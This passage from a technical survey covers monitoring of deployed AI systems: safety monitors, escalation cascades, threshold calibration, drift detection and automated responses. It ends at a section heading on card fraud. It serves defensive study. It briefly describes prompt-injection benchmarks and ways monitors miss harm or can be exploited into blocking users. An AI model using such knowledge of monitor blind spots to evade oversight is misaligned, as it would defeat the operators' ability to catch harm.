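*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* tests a simple monitor. After each step of an output, a separate verifier model estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold. The paper compares this monitor with e-valuator, a sequential test that uses a classifier trained for each step and accumulates evidence that the scores look like those of a failed output.

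The mathematics experiments used outputs from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a Mistral model, which solved 26%. At strict limits on false alarms, one version of the sequential test caught the most wrong solutions, but it exceeded the 5% and 10% limits with the Mistral model. The other version caught about as many wrong solutions as a single threshold set with high confidence. The single threshold raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution.

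That difference in timing is hard to interpret because each monitor's average covers only the failures it caught. A monitor that also catches failures with late warning signs will look slower, even if it is just as fast on the others.

The quality of the verifier mattered more than the rule applied to its scores. On FineHarm, which consists of single exchanges, the monitors used a verifier trained on examples from the same dataset and caught nearly all harmful outputs. On conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming, they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and caught fewer than 80%. A new attack would be unlike the verifier's training examples, so performance in deployment is probably closer to the lower figure.

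The same method can limit missed harms instead of false alarms, in which case n is the number of harmful calibration outputs. A 5% limit requires at least 19 harmful outputs, and with exactly 19 the monitor must catch all of them. In the running example, a uniform audit would take about 190 days to find 19. The main experiments used false alarm limits from 5% to 50%. Even the 5% limit would allow 50,000 false alarms a day, when reviewers can check only 1,000 outputs.

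### Escalating where a second check helps

Cascades commonly run a monitor that uses little compute first and escalate when its score is ambiguous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. The cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is extreme and sends the rest, 8% of cases, to a language model. The cascade had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though with wide error bars. *Beyond Linear Probes* uses a similar rule within one monitor, which computes more terms of a polynomial only for ambiguous inputs.

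Uncertainty shows where the probe may be wrong, but not whether the more expensive monitor, the "expert", would do better. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, therefore train a second probe to predict the value of escalating a case:

value = (expert's probability for the true label) − (first probe's probability for the true label).

The system escalates when the predicted value is above a threshold set by Learn-then-Test. In one case, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The first probe was confident but wrong, so a rule based on uncertainty would not have escalated, but the second probe triggered escalation. In another case, the first probe was right about a routine wrist scan and the expert was wrong. A rule based on uncertainty would have escalated and replaced the right answer with the expert's wrong one.

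The monitors had to recognise high-stakes inputs, which is a different task from recognising harmful outputs. The experiment used four datasets, each with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases:

| Dataset | Content | Development cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Conversations involving online harm | 500 | 500 |
| MTSamples | Clinical notes | 278 | 500 |
| MTS-Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 274 | 86 |
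| ToolACE | Interactions with software tools | 328 | 500 |

Pona and colleagues measured performance partly by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. With a strong expert (a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model) and a budget of escalating 35% of cases, their method scored 4.0 AUROC points and 2.8 accuracy points higher than uncertainty-based escalation. Almost all the gain came from choosing better cases to escalate, because the advantage was still 3.8 and 2.8 points when both methods ranked cases in batches and escalated the same number.

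Another experiment used a weak expert that was less accurate overall than the first probe. At the same budget, the advantage was 4.4 AUROC points and 6.6 accuracy points. The method stopped escalating at about 35% of cases, even when the budget allowed 80%, because further calls did not help. The uncertainty method always used its full budget.

Another test, run on 500 random splits of the data, shows the value of a formal calibration step. The goal was at least 80% accuracy with 90% confidence. Choosing a threshold that looked good enough on the calibration set missed the goal in 43.6% of splits. Learn-then-Test, the formal method, missed it in only 5.6%, but it returned no policy in 34% of splits, and when it did return one, it escalated more than twice as many cases as the simpler method.

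This approach needs true labels for training, including for cases the system would not have escalated. If an operator used the expert's verdicts instead, the expert would never appear to be wrong, so the operator could not discover that it was weak.

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had earlier trained a router to recognise inputs that a small safety classifier gets wrong and a large one gets right. On WildGuardMix, a perfect router would use the large classifier for only 5.09% of cases. The table shows results for the small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, and the large one, Llama Guard 3 8B. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

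| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Large classifier | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| SafeRoute | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Perfect router | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

SafeRoute had a higher F1 score than either classifier alone, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. It still missed more than a third of harmful cases, slightly fewer than the large classifier and slightly more than the small one. Even the perfect router missed 27%, because neither classifier caught those cases.

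SafeRoute's F1 score for choosing the right cases to escalate averaged 0.50 over six test sets, compared with 0.35 for the best rule based on uncertainty. The exception was OpenAI's moderation dataset, where uncertainty scored 0.42 and SafeRoute 0.35. Lee and colleagues trained the router only on WildGuardMix, and they warn that it depends heavily on how representative its training data are.

### Guarantees for several stages

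A cascade may have more than two stages, and an operator may want to know which one lets errors through. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the total error limit among the stages. At most one stage accepts each query, so the stages' contributions add up to the total risk. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets 2 of those wrong, it contributes 2% to the total, although its error rate on the queries it accepts is 20%.

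Each stage k has its own calibration set and passes if (mₖ + 1)/(nₖ + 1) is at most its share of the limit, where mₖ is the number of wrong answers the stage accepts among nₖ queries. The operator deploys the cascade only if every stage passes, and otherwise uses a fallback chosen in advance.

Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three language models on general knowledge, school mathematics and everyday reasoning. At a total limit of 45%, every stage passed on all three datasets. Their cascade was 0.7 to 2 percentage points more accurate than one certified only as a whole. But the middle model alone was cheaper to run and more accurate than their cascade on every dataset.

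Certification often failed at stricter limits. On the mathematics problems, the cascade failed at a limit of 25% because its last stage had a corrected error rate of 3.12%, above its allowance of 3.07%, although the three corrected rates added up to only 18%. This result shows which stage to fix, but also that dividing the limit among stages can lead to rejecting a cascade whose total risk is acceptable.

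A limit suited to rare harm would require far more labels. If an operator divides a limit of 1 in 10,000 equally among three stages, each stage needs at least 29,999 labelled outputs with no accepted harm. Collecting these labels for all three stages would take about 90 days of audits. If each stage's true contribution were half its allowance, the chance of all three passing with this many labels would be only about 22%.

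The guarantee also doesn't cover some answers that users receive. Sun and colleagues count the loss as zero when the cascade falls back on an answer that no stage accepted, or when the cascade fails certification and the fallback policy takes over. A safety system would need a fallback that is itself safe, such as blocking the output.

### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks cases over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to use one threshold, usually with few false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds with 95% confidence for false alarm limits of 5% and 10%, and then measured how many positive cases the monitors caught. Monitors that combined activations with information from the visible text gave these results on two tasks:

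| Task | AUROC | Caught at the 5% limit | Caught at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Predicting that a model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |

The low 64% may be partly due to limited calibration data. With only 69 negative cases, the threshold had to be the highest score among them. The actual false alarm rate was 0.7%, so more data might have justified a lower threshold that caught more cases.

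Following the reasoning behind the rule of three, certifying a 5% false alarm limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless calibration cases when the threshold is set at their highest score. Gao's test with web-browsing agents had only 23 independent negative cases, so the method set no threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.87. In the running example, limiting false alarms to about 1,000 a day would take roughly 3,000 harmless outputs, or three days of audits. An operator can therefore certify a false alarm limit quickly, but doing so does not show how many harms the monitor catches.

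False alarms also accumulate within a task. If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate at each check and the errors are independent, ten checks give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. For this reason, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calibrates on whole sessions, where a single false flag can interrupt legitimate work. Its calibration set also includes deployment data.

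Gao's hardest test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by a tool contains malicious instructions for an agent. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% limit it raised no alarms, so it missed all 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for a 10% limit, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. If calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%.

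These figures come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one type of attack, with fewer positive cases than the 40 that Gao had required in advance. Each case combined ten attempts at a task, so the rates for a single attempt would differ. The result still clearly shows a monitor that ranks cases well but is useless at the chosen threshold.

Choosing a monitor by AUROC can favor one that catches less at the chosen false alarm limit. In an exploratory test on refusals, training for performance at low false alarm rates reduced AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share caught at a 10% false alarm limit from 78% to 81%. A similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced the share caught from 72% to 57%.

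### When calibration can certify nothing

Sometimes no threshold can meet the target without withholding many outputs. Let μ be the share of all outputs that are wrong, α the allowed share among released outputs and p the share released. Released errors then make up at most αp of all outputs, and withheld errors at most 1 − p. Together they must account for μ, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives

share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

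Before calibration, Kotte checks the minimum share of answers a model must withhold to meet an error target. A model with a 24% error rate at extracting names from text would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to meet a 10% target. This minimum is achievable only if the confidence score ranks errors perfectly. Kotte tried three certification methods on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of 20% or less. The methods succeeded in only 51, 72 and 80 cases.

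When harm is rare, a service may have to withhold few outputs but still need many labels to certify that it meets its target. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a target of 1 in 100,000, the service would in principle have to withhold only about 90 of its million daily outputs. The number of labels needed for certification also depends heavily on the statistical method. The table applies Kotte's three methods and an exact binomial test to a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 90% confidence, assuming that reviewers find no harm in a random sample of released outputs.

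| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound, which ignores the variance | about 150 million |
| Empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance | about 70,000 |
| Betting, with the largest bet that Kotte allows | about 46,000 |
| Exact binomial test | about 23,000 |

An operator would need about 410 years of audits with the Hoeffding bound, compared with 23 days with the binomial test. A failed certification may therefore reflect the choice of method as much as the safety of the system.

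### Base rates and labels outside the benchmark

A test set with many harmful cases makes flags look far more reliable than they would be in deployment. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the formula for precision at a base rate π:

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate].

SafeRoute's precision and recall on WildGuardMix imply a false positive rate of about 2.2%. With that rate and the same recall, its precision would be as follows:

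| Share of cases that are harmful | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test set | 97% |
| 17%, as in WildGuardMix | 86% |
| 0.01%, as in the running example | 0.3% |

In the running example, SafeRoute would correctly flag about 64 harmful outputs a day and wrongly flag about 21,700 harmless ones. The small classifier alone would wrongly flag about 62,000. SafeRoute would therefore still improve on the small classifier despite the change in base rate, but reviewers could check less than a twentieth of its flags.

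*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect false citations, makes the general point that the order of tools by precision is the same at any base rate if their recall and false positive rates don't change, but their order by accuracy can reverse as the base rate changes. On a balanced test, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate is 92.5% accurate, and one with 70% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate is about 85% accurate. In the running example, the first monitor would catch 20 more harmful outputs a day but raise about 49,000 more false alarms.

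The false positive rate depends on which harmless cases the test includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that three detectors flagged deliberately difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones. One of them had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks. SafeRoute's published results imply false positive rates from 0.6% to 19% across its six test sets. Its precision in the running example could therefore be well above or below 0.3%, and the operator would have to measure the false positive rate on live traffic.

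Benchmarks also avoid selective feedback. If a service labels only the outputs that its monitor escalates, its records contain only harms that the monitor caught, so recall calculated from them would be 100%. Calibrating on live traffic therefore also requires random audits of released outputs.

If the labels came from user reports, the newest calibration cases in the running example would be two weeks old, and the traffic might have drifted since. Randomly splitting a benchmark avoids this problem because it makes the calibration and test cases similar. When they differ, fixed thresholds can fail, as they did in most of Kotte's transfers between datasets.

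## Streaming experiments on changing data

A threshold that passed its calibration test can fail once the traffic changes. Streaming experiments measure how quickly a method detects such a change, and some also test how it then responds.

### What an operator can see without labels

Some signals are available as soon as the model produces an output. An operator can train a classifier to distinguish this week's requests from those of a reference period. If the classifier succeeds on requests it has not seen, the inputs have changed. The operator can also track the distribution of risk scores, the monitor's average uncertainty and how often two monitors disagree.

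These signals can be very sensitive. If the share of outputs with high risk scores rose from 1% to 1.1% in the running example, the daily count would go from 10,000 to 11,000. That increase is about ten times the usual random variation if outputs are independent, so the operator would notice it within a day. But it might only mean that people were asking harmless questions about a poisoning case in the news.

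A dangerous change can also leave every such signal unchanged. Suppose the service recommends a software package in 200 outputs a day. One night, attackers take over the package and add malicious code. Users still ask the same questions, the model gives the same answers, and the monitor gives the same scores.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with high scores | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful ones among them | 60 | 60 |
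| Outputs with low scores | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Harmful ones among them | 40 | 240 |

Harm has tripled, but everything the operator can compute without labels has the same distribution on both days. Any label-free test is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm on either day, so it detects the change no more often than it raises false alarms. A second monitor would not help, because it would receive the same text and disagree with the first as often as before. To detect the change, the operator needs a label or outside information, such as a security notice.

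Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, and concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Lenders face concept shift too. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a credit model can keep ranking applicants in nearly the same order while their actual chances of default change.

### Uncertainty in place of labels

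A label-free method can estimate errors only by assuming something about how they look. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, state such an assumption precisely. They monitor classifiers that keep updating themselves on unlabelled inputs, and they use the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors. Labels are available only for data from before deployment. In its simplest form, their bound is

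current error rate ≥ (share of cases now uncertain) − (share of original cases that were uncertain but right).

If the model is uncertain about 30% of current cases and was uncertain but right about 5% of the original cases, at least 25% of its current predictions are wrong, provided that the share of uncertain but right cases has not grown by more than the current share of confident but wrong ones. A shift that made the model uncertain about cases it still got right could break this condition and cause a false alarm.

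In tests on several datasets, types of shift and adaptation methods, the alarm reliably detected excessive error without false alarms. However, it compares the original error rate with the average since deployment, so it reacts more slowly after a long period of low error. For example, if the error rate is 5% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 25%, the average would take about another 333 batches to pass an operator's limit of 10%, even with perfect estimates.

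Confident mistakes are a more serious problem because they add nothing to the estimated error, so the alarm may never sound. The condition still holds when they occur, so false alarms remain under control.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained simple toxicity classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then disturbed the embeddings to imitate a model update, without retraining the classifiers. AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifiers made 72% of their errors with a confidence above 0.8. An operator who watched average confidence might not have noticed that the classifiers could no longer tell toxic text from harmless text.

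The experiment does not show that small model updates cause such failures. The disturbance was artificial, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, and probably much larger than they state. They equate the noise level of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°. But if each of 896 coordinates receives independent noise of that size, the total noise has a length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which rotates an embedding of length 1 by about 30°.

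They also report a collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This shift moves all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, so it should barely affect their ranking. The result therefore needs an independent check.

Their practical advice to test the classifier with labelled data at every model update is still sound. This is easier than detecting an attack, because the operator knows when the update will happen. The operator can also reuse old labelled texts, since a new embedding does not change whether a comment is toxic.

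### A bet against "nothing has changed"

When labels do arrive, the operator has to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm. A test martingale measures this evidence as the wealth accumulated through a series of fair bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, similar to the earlier bet on whether a more permissive threshold was safe. If the operator starts with a wealth of 1 and raises the alarm when it reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

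*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bases the bets on how strange each new case is, measured, for example, by the gap between the predicted and true values. Let p be the share of cases so far that are at least as strange as the new one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bettor who expects strange cases can multiply the wealth by 1.5 − p after each case. A strange case with p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 by 0.6. The multiplier averages 1 if nothing has changed. If a change confined p to values between 0 and 0.6, the wealth would typically reach 100 after about 27 cases.

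A standard test martingale also raises an alarm for harmless changes, such as a hospital's patients becoming younger, which may even make a model that predicts sepsis more accurate. WATCH therefore runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. When the second martingale detects a change, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new inputs, and the main martingale then tests whether only the mix of inputs has changed. If the main martingale still raises an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests concept shift.

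The table shows the average number of cases between a concept shift and the alarm. Both methods limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

| Data | WATCH | Tracking the error rate directly |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The advantage mostly disappeared under a looser criterion, which only requires false alarms to be at least 20,000 cases apart on average. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 cases, compared with 111, 154 and 193.

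The main martingale needs the true label of every case it bets on, and in these experiments the labels were available immediately. User reports would come too late and too rarely to provide these labels. Only the martingale on inputs works without labels, but it would not detect the package takeover.

Random audits would supply labels quickly, but nearly all of them would be "harmless". Suppose the operator knew that harm would triple and placed the best possible bet. Each harmful output found would triple the wealth, and each harmless one would reduce it by 0.02%. After the change, it would take about 36,000 audits for the wealth to reach 100, or 36 days of the reviewers' time.

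### Labels that take years to mature

Mortgage lenders wait much longer for their labels. A loan in good standing after one year may default in its third, but it is recorded as good until then. The newest loans therefore look safest, and a drift detector can report a falling default rate when the true rate has not changed.

*Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) proves that more data can make this error worse. It studies methods that choose how much past data to use, including ADWIN, which discards older data when the older and newer parts of its window have different averages. With enough unfinished labels, these methods correctly detect that the newest loans differ from the rest, but the difference is only their age. The methods then keep just the newest loans, which have the least complete labels.

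The remedy is to divide each group's observed defaults by the share expected at its age, much as Vernade and colleagues correct for delayed purchases. On US mortgages, this cut ADWIN's false alarms about a falling default rate from 15 to between 2 and 4, depending on how the researchers estimated the expected shares. The correction also made ADWIN miss more real changes. With one way of estimating the shares, false alarms and missed changes totaled 17, compared with 15 without the correction.

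The correction did more for predictions. Classifiers trained on unfinished labels predicted default rates for recent loans that were too low, with a typical error of 66% for 2006–2012 and 59% for 2013–2018. The standard correction reduced these errors to 49% and 26%. In a preregistered replication, corrected labels cut the error by 73% on small-business loans and by 91% on federal civil cases.

These corrections assume that new loans default on the same timetable as old ones. In one example, a new group of loans defaults 30% faster than earlier groups, but its true seven-year default rate is 10% lower. After two years, the standard correction would give an estimate 7% higher than the earlier groups' rate. In a similar example, estimating the new group's own timetable from those two years would take 58 times as much data for the same precision. A new model version whose harms come to light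 sooner could likewise look more dangerous than the old one when it is safer.

A change in how much harm occurs also calls for a different response from a change in which outputs are harmful. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates the two for mortgage prepayments, which become known each month. Its test takes the number of prepayments as given and uses only which loans prepaid. Suppose one of three loans prepays, and the model's scores, measured as log-odds, are 0, 1 and 2. If the scores are still right about relative risk, the chances that it was the first, second or third loan are 9%, 24% and 67%. These chances are the same whether prepayment is rare or common that month, so a refinancing boom does not affect the test.

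On data from 2016 onwards, the monitor for the number of prepayments raised an alarm in January 2018 for two models, one retrained every year and one left unchanged. In April 2018, a monitor for relative risk signalled that the unchanged model's scores had become less informative. An alarm from the first monitor is a reason to adjust the overall level of the predictions, while one from the second is a reason to re-examine the model.

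This separation takes time. In a simulation, Xu's monitor took a median of 45 months to detect a large loss of information in the scores. A simpler monitor took 16 months but also raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the number of prepayments had changed.

### A controller that chooses its own response

An alarm leaves the operator to decide how to respond. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that chooses the response itself. It uses unlabelled signals to estimate what kind of change is under way and a few labels to assess whether the model is still safe.

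The controller assigns a probability to each of four possibilities: no change, a change in inputs, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and a change confined to a subgroup. It compares recent embeddings and uncertainty with those from a reference period, and adds a measure of calibration once delayed labels arrive. The researchers trained it to distinguish the four cases on 200 artificial episodes per dataset.

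It then picks n recent cases at random, requests their labels, and computes an upper bound on the error rate:

U = observed error rate + √[ln(π²n²/(6δₜ)) / (2n)].

Here δₜ = 6δ/(π²t²) is the share of the permitted failure probability δ that the method assigns to step t. These shares add up to at most δ, so the bounds hold at all steps simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

If U is within the limit, the controller picks the mild response with the highest expected benefit after subtracting any penalty for the response. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to a change in inputs, and adapting the model would be worth 2 units in that case and nothing otherwise. The expected benefit is 1.4 units, so adapting is worthwhile if the penalty is 1 unit. If U is above the limit, the controller hands cases to a fallback such as human review. It also schedules either retraining or a return to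 an earlier version of the model, with a minimum wait between such steps.

The researchers set the cost of a label at 0.05, recalibration at 0.2, handing over cases at 0.3, adaptation at 1, a rollback at 1.5 and retraining at 12. A fixed budget limits the total number of labels.

They tested the controller on tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17), on pictures of objects in different styles (DomainNet) and on a stream of small photographs with artificial changes. Labels arrived 50 steps late, the limit on the error rate was 20%, and δ was 5%. All methods received the same warning signals. These are the results for Camelyon17:

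| Method | Total cost | Steps above the limit | Steps to detection | Steps to recovery | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 | 71% |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 18 | 74 | 79% |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 | 77% |
| Abstaining when uncertain | 9.8 | 14 | 24 | 160 | 74% |
| Controller without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 | 78% |
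| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 | 81% |

The full controller exceeded the limit on one step in DomainNet and none in the artificial stream, while the version without the bound exceeded it on 11 and 8 steps, respectively. This comparison is the most informative because the two versions differ only in whether the bound can override the usual choice.

The figures do not fit the researchers' definitions, though. They define recovery time as the number of steps until the error rate returns to the limit, so a recovery time of 62 steps means 62 steps above the limit, not zero. Constant adaptation has a cost of 1 per step, so a total cost of 58 implies a stream of 58 steps, but recovery took up to 210 steps. The ranking of the methods may be right, but the numbers are unreliable as measurements of safety or cost.

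Because labels arrive late, the bound covers only cases that are at least 50 steps old and cannot react to a sudden change any sooner. Detection on Camelyon17 took only 20 steps, so the first alarm came from unlabelled signals. In the artificial concept shift, the images stay the same and only the correct labels change, so the controller can rely only on delayed labels, as an operator would after the package takeover.

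The bound is also poorly suited to rare harm. Even if reviewers find no errors, it takes about 180 labels to bring the bound below 20% at the first step, and about 370 at step 1,000. Bringing it below a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take more than two billion labels, because it builds on the Hoeffding bound.

### Retraining the monitor after an alarm

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracks five kinds of change in online comments and the classifier that monitors them: overall wording, attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, its predicted toxicity and the toxic comments it misses. An unusual value on any one of these triggers an update, which retrains a small part of the classifier on a mix of examples, 60% of them chosen mainly because the classifier was likely to miss their toxicity.

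On later comments from the same source as the training data, the update raised recall from 84.5% to 87.8%. On DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote partly to fool classifiers, recall rose from 71.1% to 85.2%. The separate signals were also useful, because the identity-attack measure changed in a case where overall wording did not trigger an update.

These gains depend on labels that an operator would seldom have. The monitor for missed toxicity and the selection of training examples both used the true labels. Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead in live use, but their experiments do not show how well these would work. In the running example, reviewers who spend half their time on low-scoring outputs find a harmful one about every 50 days, far too rarely to build a training set.

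Letting any single signal trigger an update also causes more false alarms. DriftGuard compares each of seven measurements with its own threshold. If each measurement independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the system would retrain needlessly about 25 times a year.

### What it costs to act on a false alarm

An unnecessary intervention can do more damage than the change in data it was meant to correct. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a common adjustment that recalculates an image classifier's internal averages from the latest images and also uses mirrored copies. The adjustment worked well when images of different classes arrived mixed together, but when they arrived grouped by class, accuracy fell to 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unadjusted model.

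A few labels were enough to prevent most of this damage. A controller that used labels to choose between the available versions for each batch reached 51.3% on the grouped images. In another test, always applying an intervention reduced accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, but applying it only when three well-chosen labels supported it raised accuracy by 2.3 points. The labels arrived immediately, so the result is a best case for safety monitoring. Zhang and colleagues also show that if the labelled cases are biased enough to favour the wrong option, more labels only increase the controller's confidence in that option. Labelling only escalated outputs could cause this problem.

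An intervention can also look successful by the wrong measure. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a system that decides which lung cancer patients need human review. The outcome, an event within two years, was less common in the new group of patients, so the researchers corrected the risk scores for the lower rate. The correction reduced the number of reviews, but partly by clearing patients who went on to have the event.

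The system's overall guarantee did not rule this out. When 22.8% of patients have the event, a method that gives 90% of all patients a correct set of possible outcomes can still be wrong for up to 44% of those who have it. In the running example, even a 99.99% guarantee would allow a system to miss every harmful output.

The experiments probably exaggerate the advantage of automatic action over a simple alarm. In the comparison by Lamaakal and colleagues, nobody responds to the alarm-only system's warnings, so its 210-step recovery happened without any intervention. A fairer baseline would include an engineer who investigates each alarm after a realistic delay.

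Whether to act on an alarm immediately depends on how often alarms are real and how much damage the response does. Suppose a real change happens on one day in 100. A detector catches it 80% of the time and raises false alarms on 5% of other days, so only about 14% of its alarms are real. Suppose also that an automatic response prevents 100 harmful outputs a day during a real change, but blocks 10,000 harmless outputs a day whether or not the change is real. It then prevents an average of 14 harmful outputs per day of blocking, which is worthwhile only if one harmful output is worse than about 700 wrongful blocks.

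Having an engineer check first would avoid most of the needless blocking, but a check that took a day would let through an average of 14 more harmful outputs per alarm. Rolling back to a nearly equivalent model version does much less damage when the alarm is false, so an operator could reasonably automate rollbacks and leave broad blocking to a person. Adjusting thresholds and capping the number of outputs awaiting labels are other automatic responses that are easy to reverse.

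Attackers could also exploit automatic blocking by sending unusual but harmless requests until the controller shut out ordinary users. Reviewers would have to keep auditing blocked outputs to find out when the danger had passed.

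## Observations and incident reports from deployed systems

Few operators publish how much harm their monitors miss, and outsiders can rarely check the published figures. The most detailed public accounts come from an image-sharing platform, a card-payment company and two chatbot developers. These operators rely on samples, late complaints, model judges and user ratings because none of them has a prompt and reliable harm label for every case.

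### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest's system for measuring prevalence, introduced in the first section, has run daily for over a year. Dobi and colleagues count views rather than posts:

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ,

where Cⱼ is the number of views of item j that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if not. If one post in 100 violates the policy but draws half of all views, the prevalence is 50%.

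The system draws its sample in a single pass through tens of millions of items. For each item, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(U)/w, where w is the item's sampling weight, based on views and risk score. It keeps the items with the smallest results. An item with ten times the weight is about ten times as likely to enter the sample, if the sample is a small part of the whole. Inverse probability weighting then corrects the estimate for these unequal chances.

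With the same number of labels, using the risk score finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Relying on it too heavily, by using its fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with tiny chances of selection dominated the estimate.

A language model labels the sampled items. According to Dobi and colleagues, labels arrive about 15 times faster than with human review alone, at less than a tenth of the cost. Pinterest could therefore replace monthly or quarterly studies with daily ones. Before it launches a measurement, Pinterest checks the model against labels from policy experts and against majority votes of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random subset of each day's sample.

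These checks matter most when the model changes. Individual models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points below that of a single trained reviewer to 8 points above it. If nothing else changed, a 14-point drop in recall would mean that the model flags at least 14% fewer true violations. Measured prevalence would fall by less if many flags were false, but the fall could still be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

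The table shows typical settings for three policy areas. The last column gives the smallest week-to-week change that a standard test would detect 80% of the time.

| Policy area | Labels per day | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

The system alerts the person on call when the weekly average moves by more than this amount. Sampling error alone would cause an alert in about 0.5% of comparisons, but a real change of exactly that amount would cause one half the time. A change in area A would have to be about 7.8% to have an 80% chance of causing an alert.

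After an alert, the language model labels the same items again, and experts examine the flagged items that contribute most to the estimate. If mislabeling by the model caused the alert, Pinterest re-estimates the model's error rates and corrects the figures for the affected days. Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises as suspect until this check is complete, because false positives distort the measured rate of rare violations more than misses do. A sudden fall also deserves suspicion, because a model that begins to miss violations would cause one, and experts who look only at flagged items would not find the reason.

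Pinterest normally reports prevalence without correcting for label errors. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias approaches the smallest detectable change. Dobi and colleagues found that, in many areas, labelling decisions and shifts in topics cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does. More labels would not reduce that variation.

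The company withholds the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations and the quality of its models in each policy area. Outsiders can test the method on simulated data, but they cannot tell whether violations occur in one view in a thousand or one in a million, or what share of the models' flags are wrong.

Dobi and colleagues found that measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports across policies, though they don't publish a coefficient. They conclude that the measurements provide information that reports do not. This is plausible, since users report some violations much more readily than others, but errors in the measured prevalence would also weaken the correlation.

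An AI developer could copy Pinterest's sampling method but probably couldn't match its precision. Detecting changes of 5% to 6.5% implies at least 500 violations in each day's sample. In the running example, an operator who labeled all million daily outputs perfectly would find only about 700 harmful ones a week, and could reliably detect a change in the underlying rate only if it was about 15% or more from one week to the next. A label at Pinterest also covers every view of an item, whereas usually only one user sees a chatbot's reply.

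### Two streams of labels in card fraud

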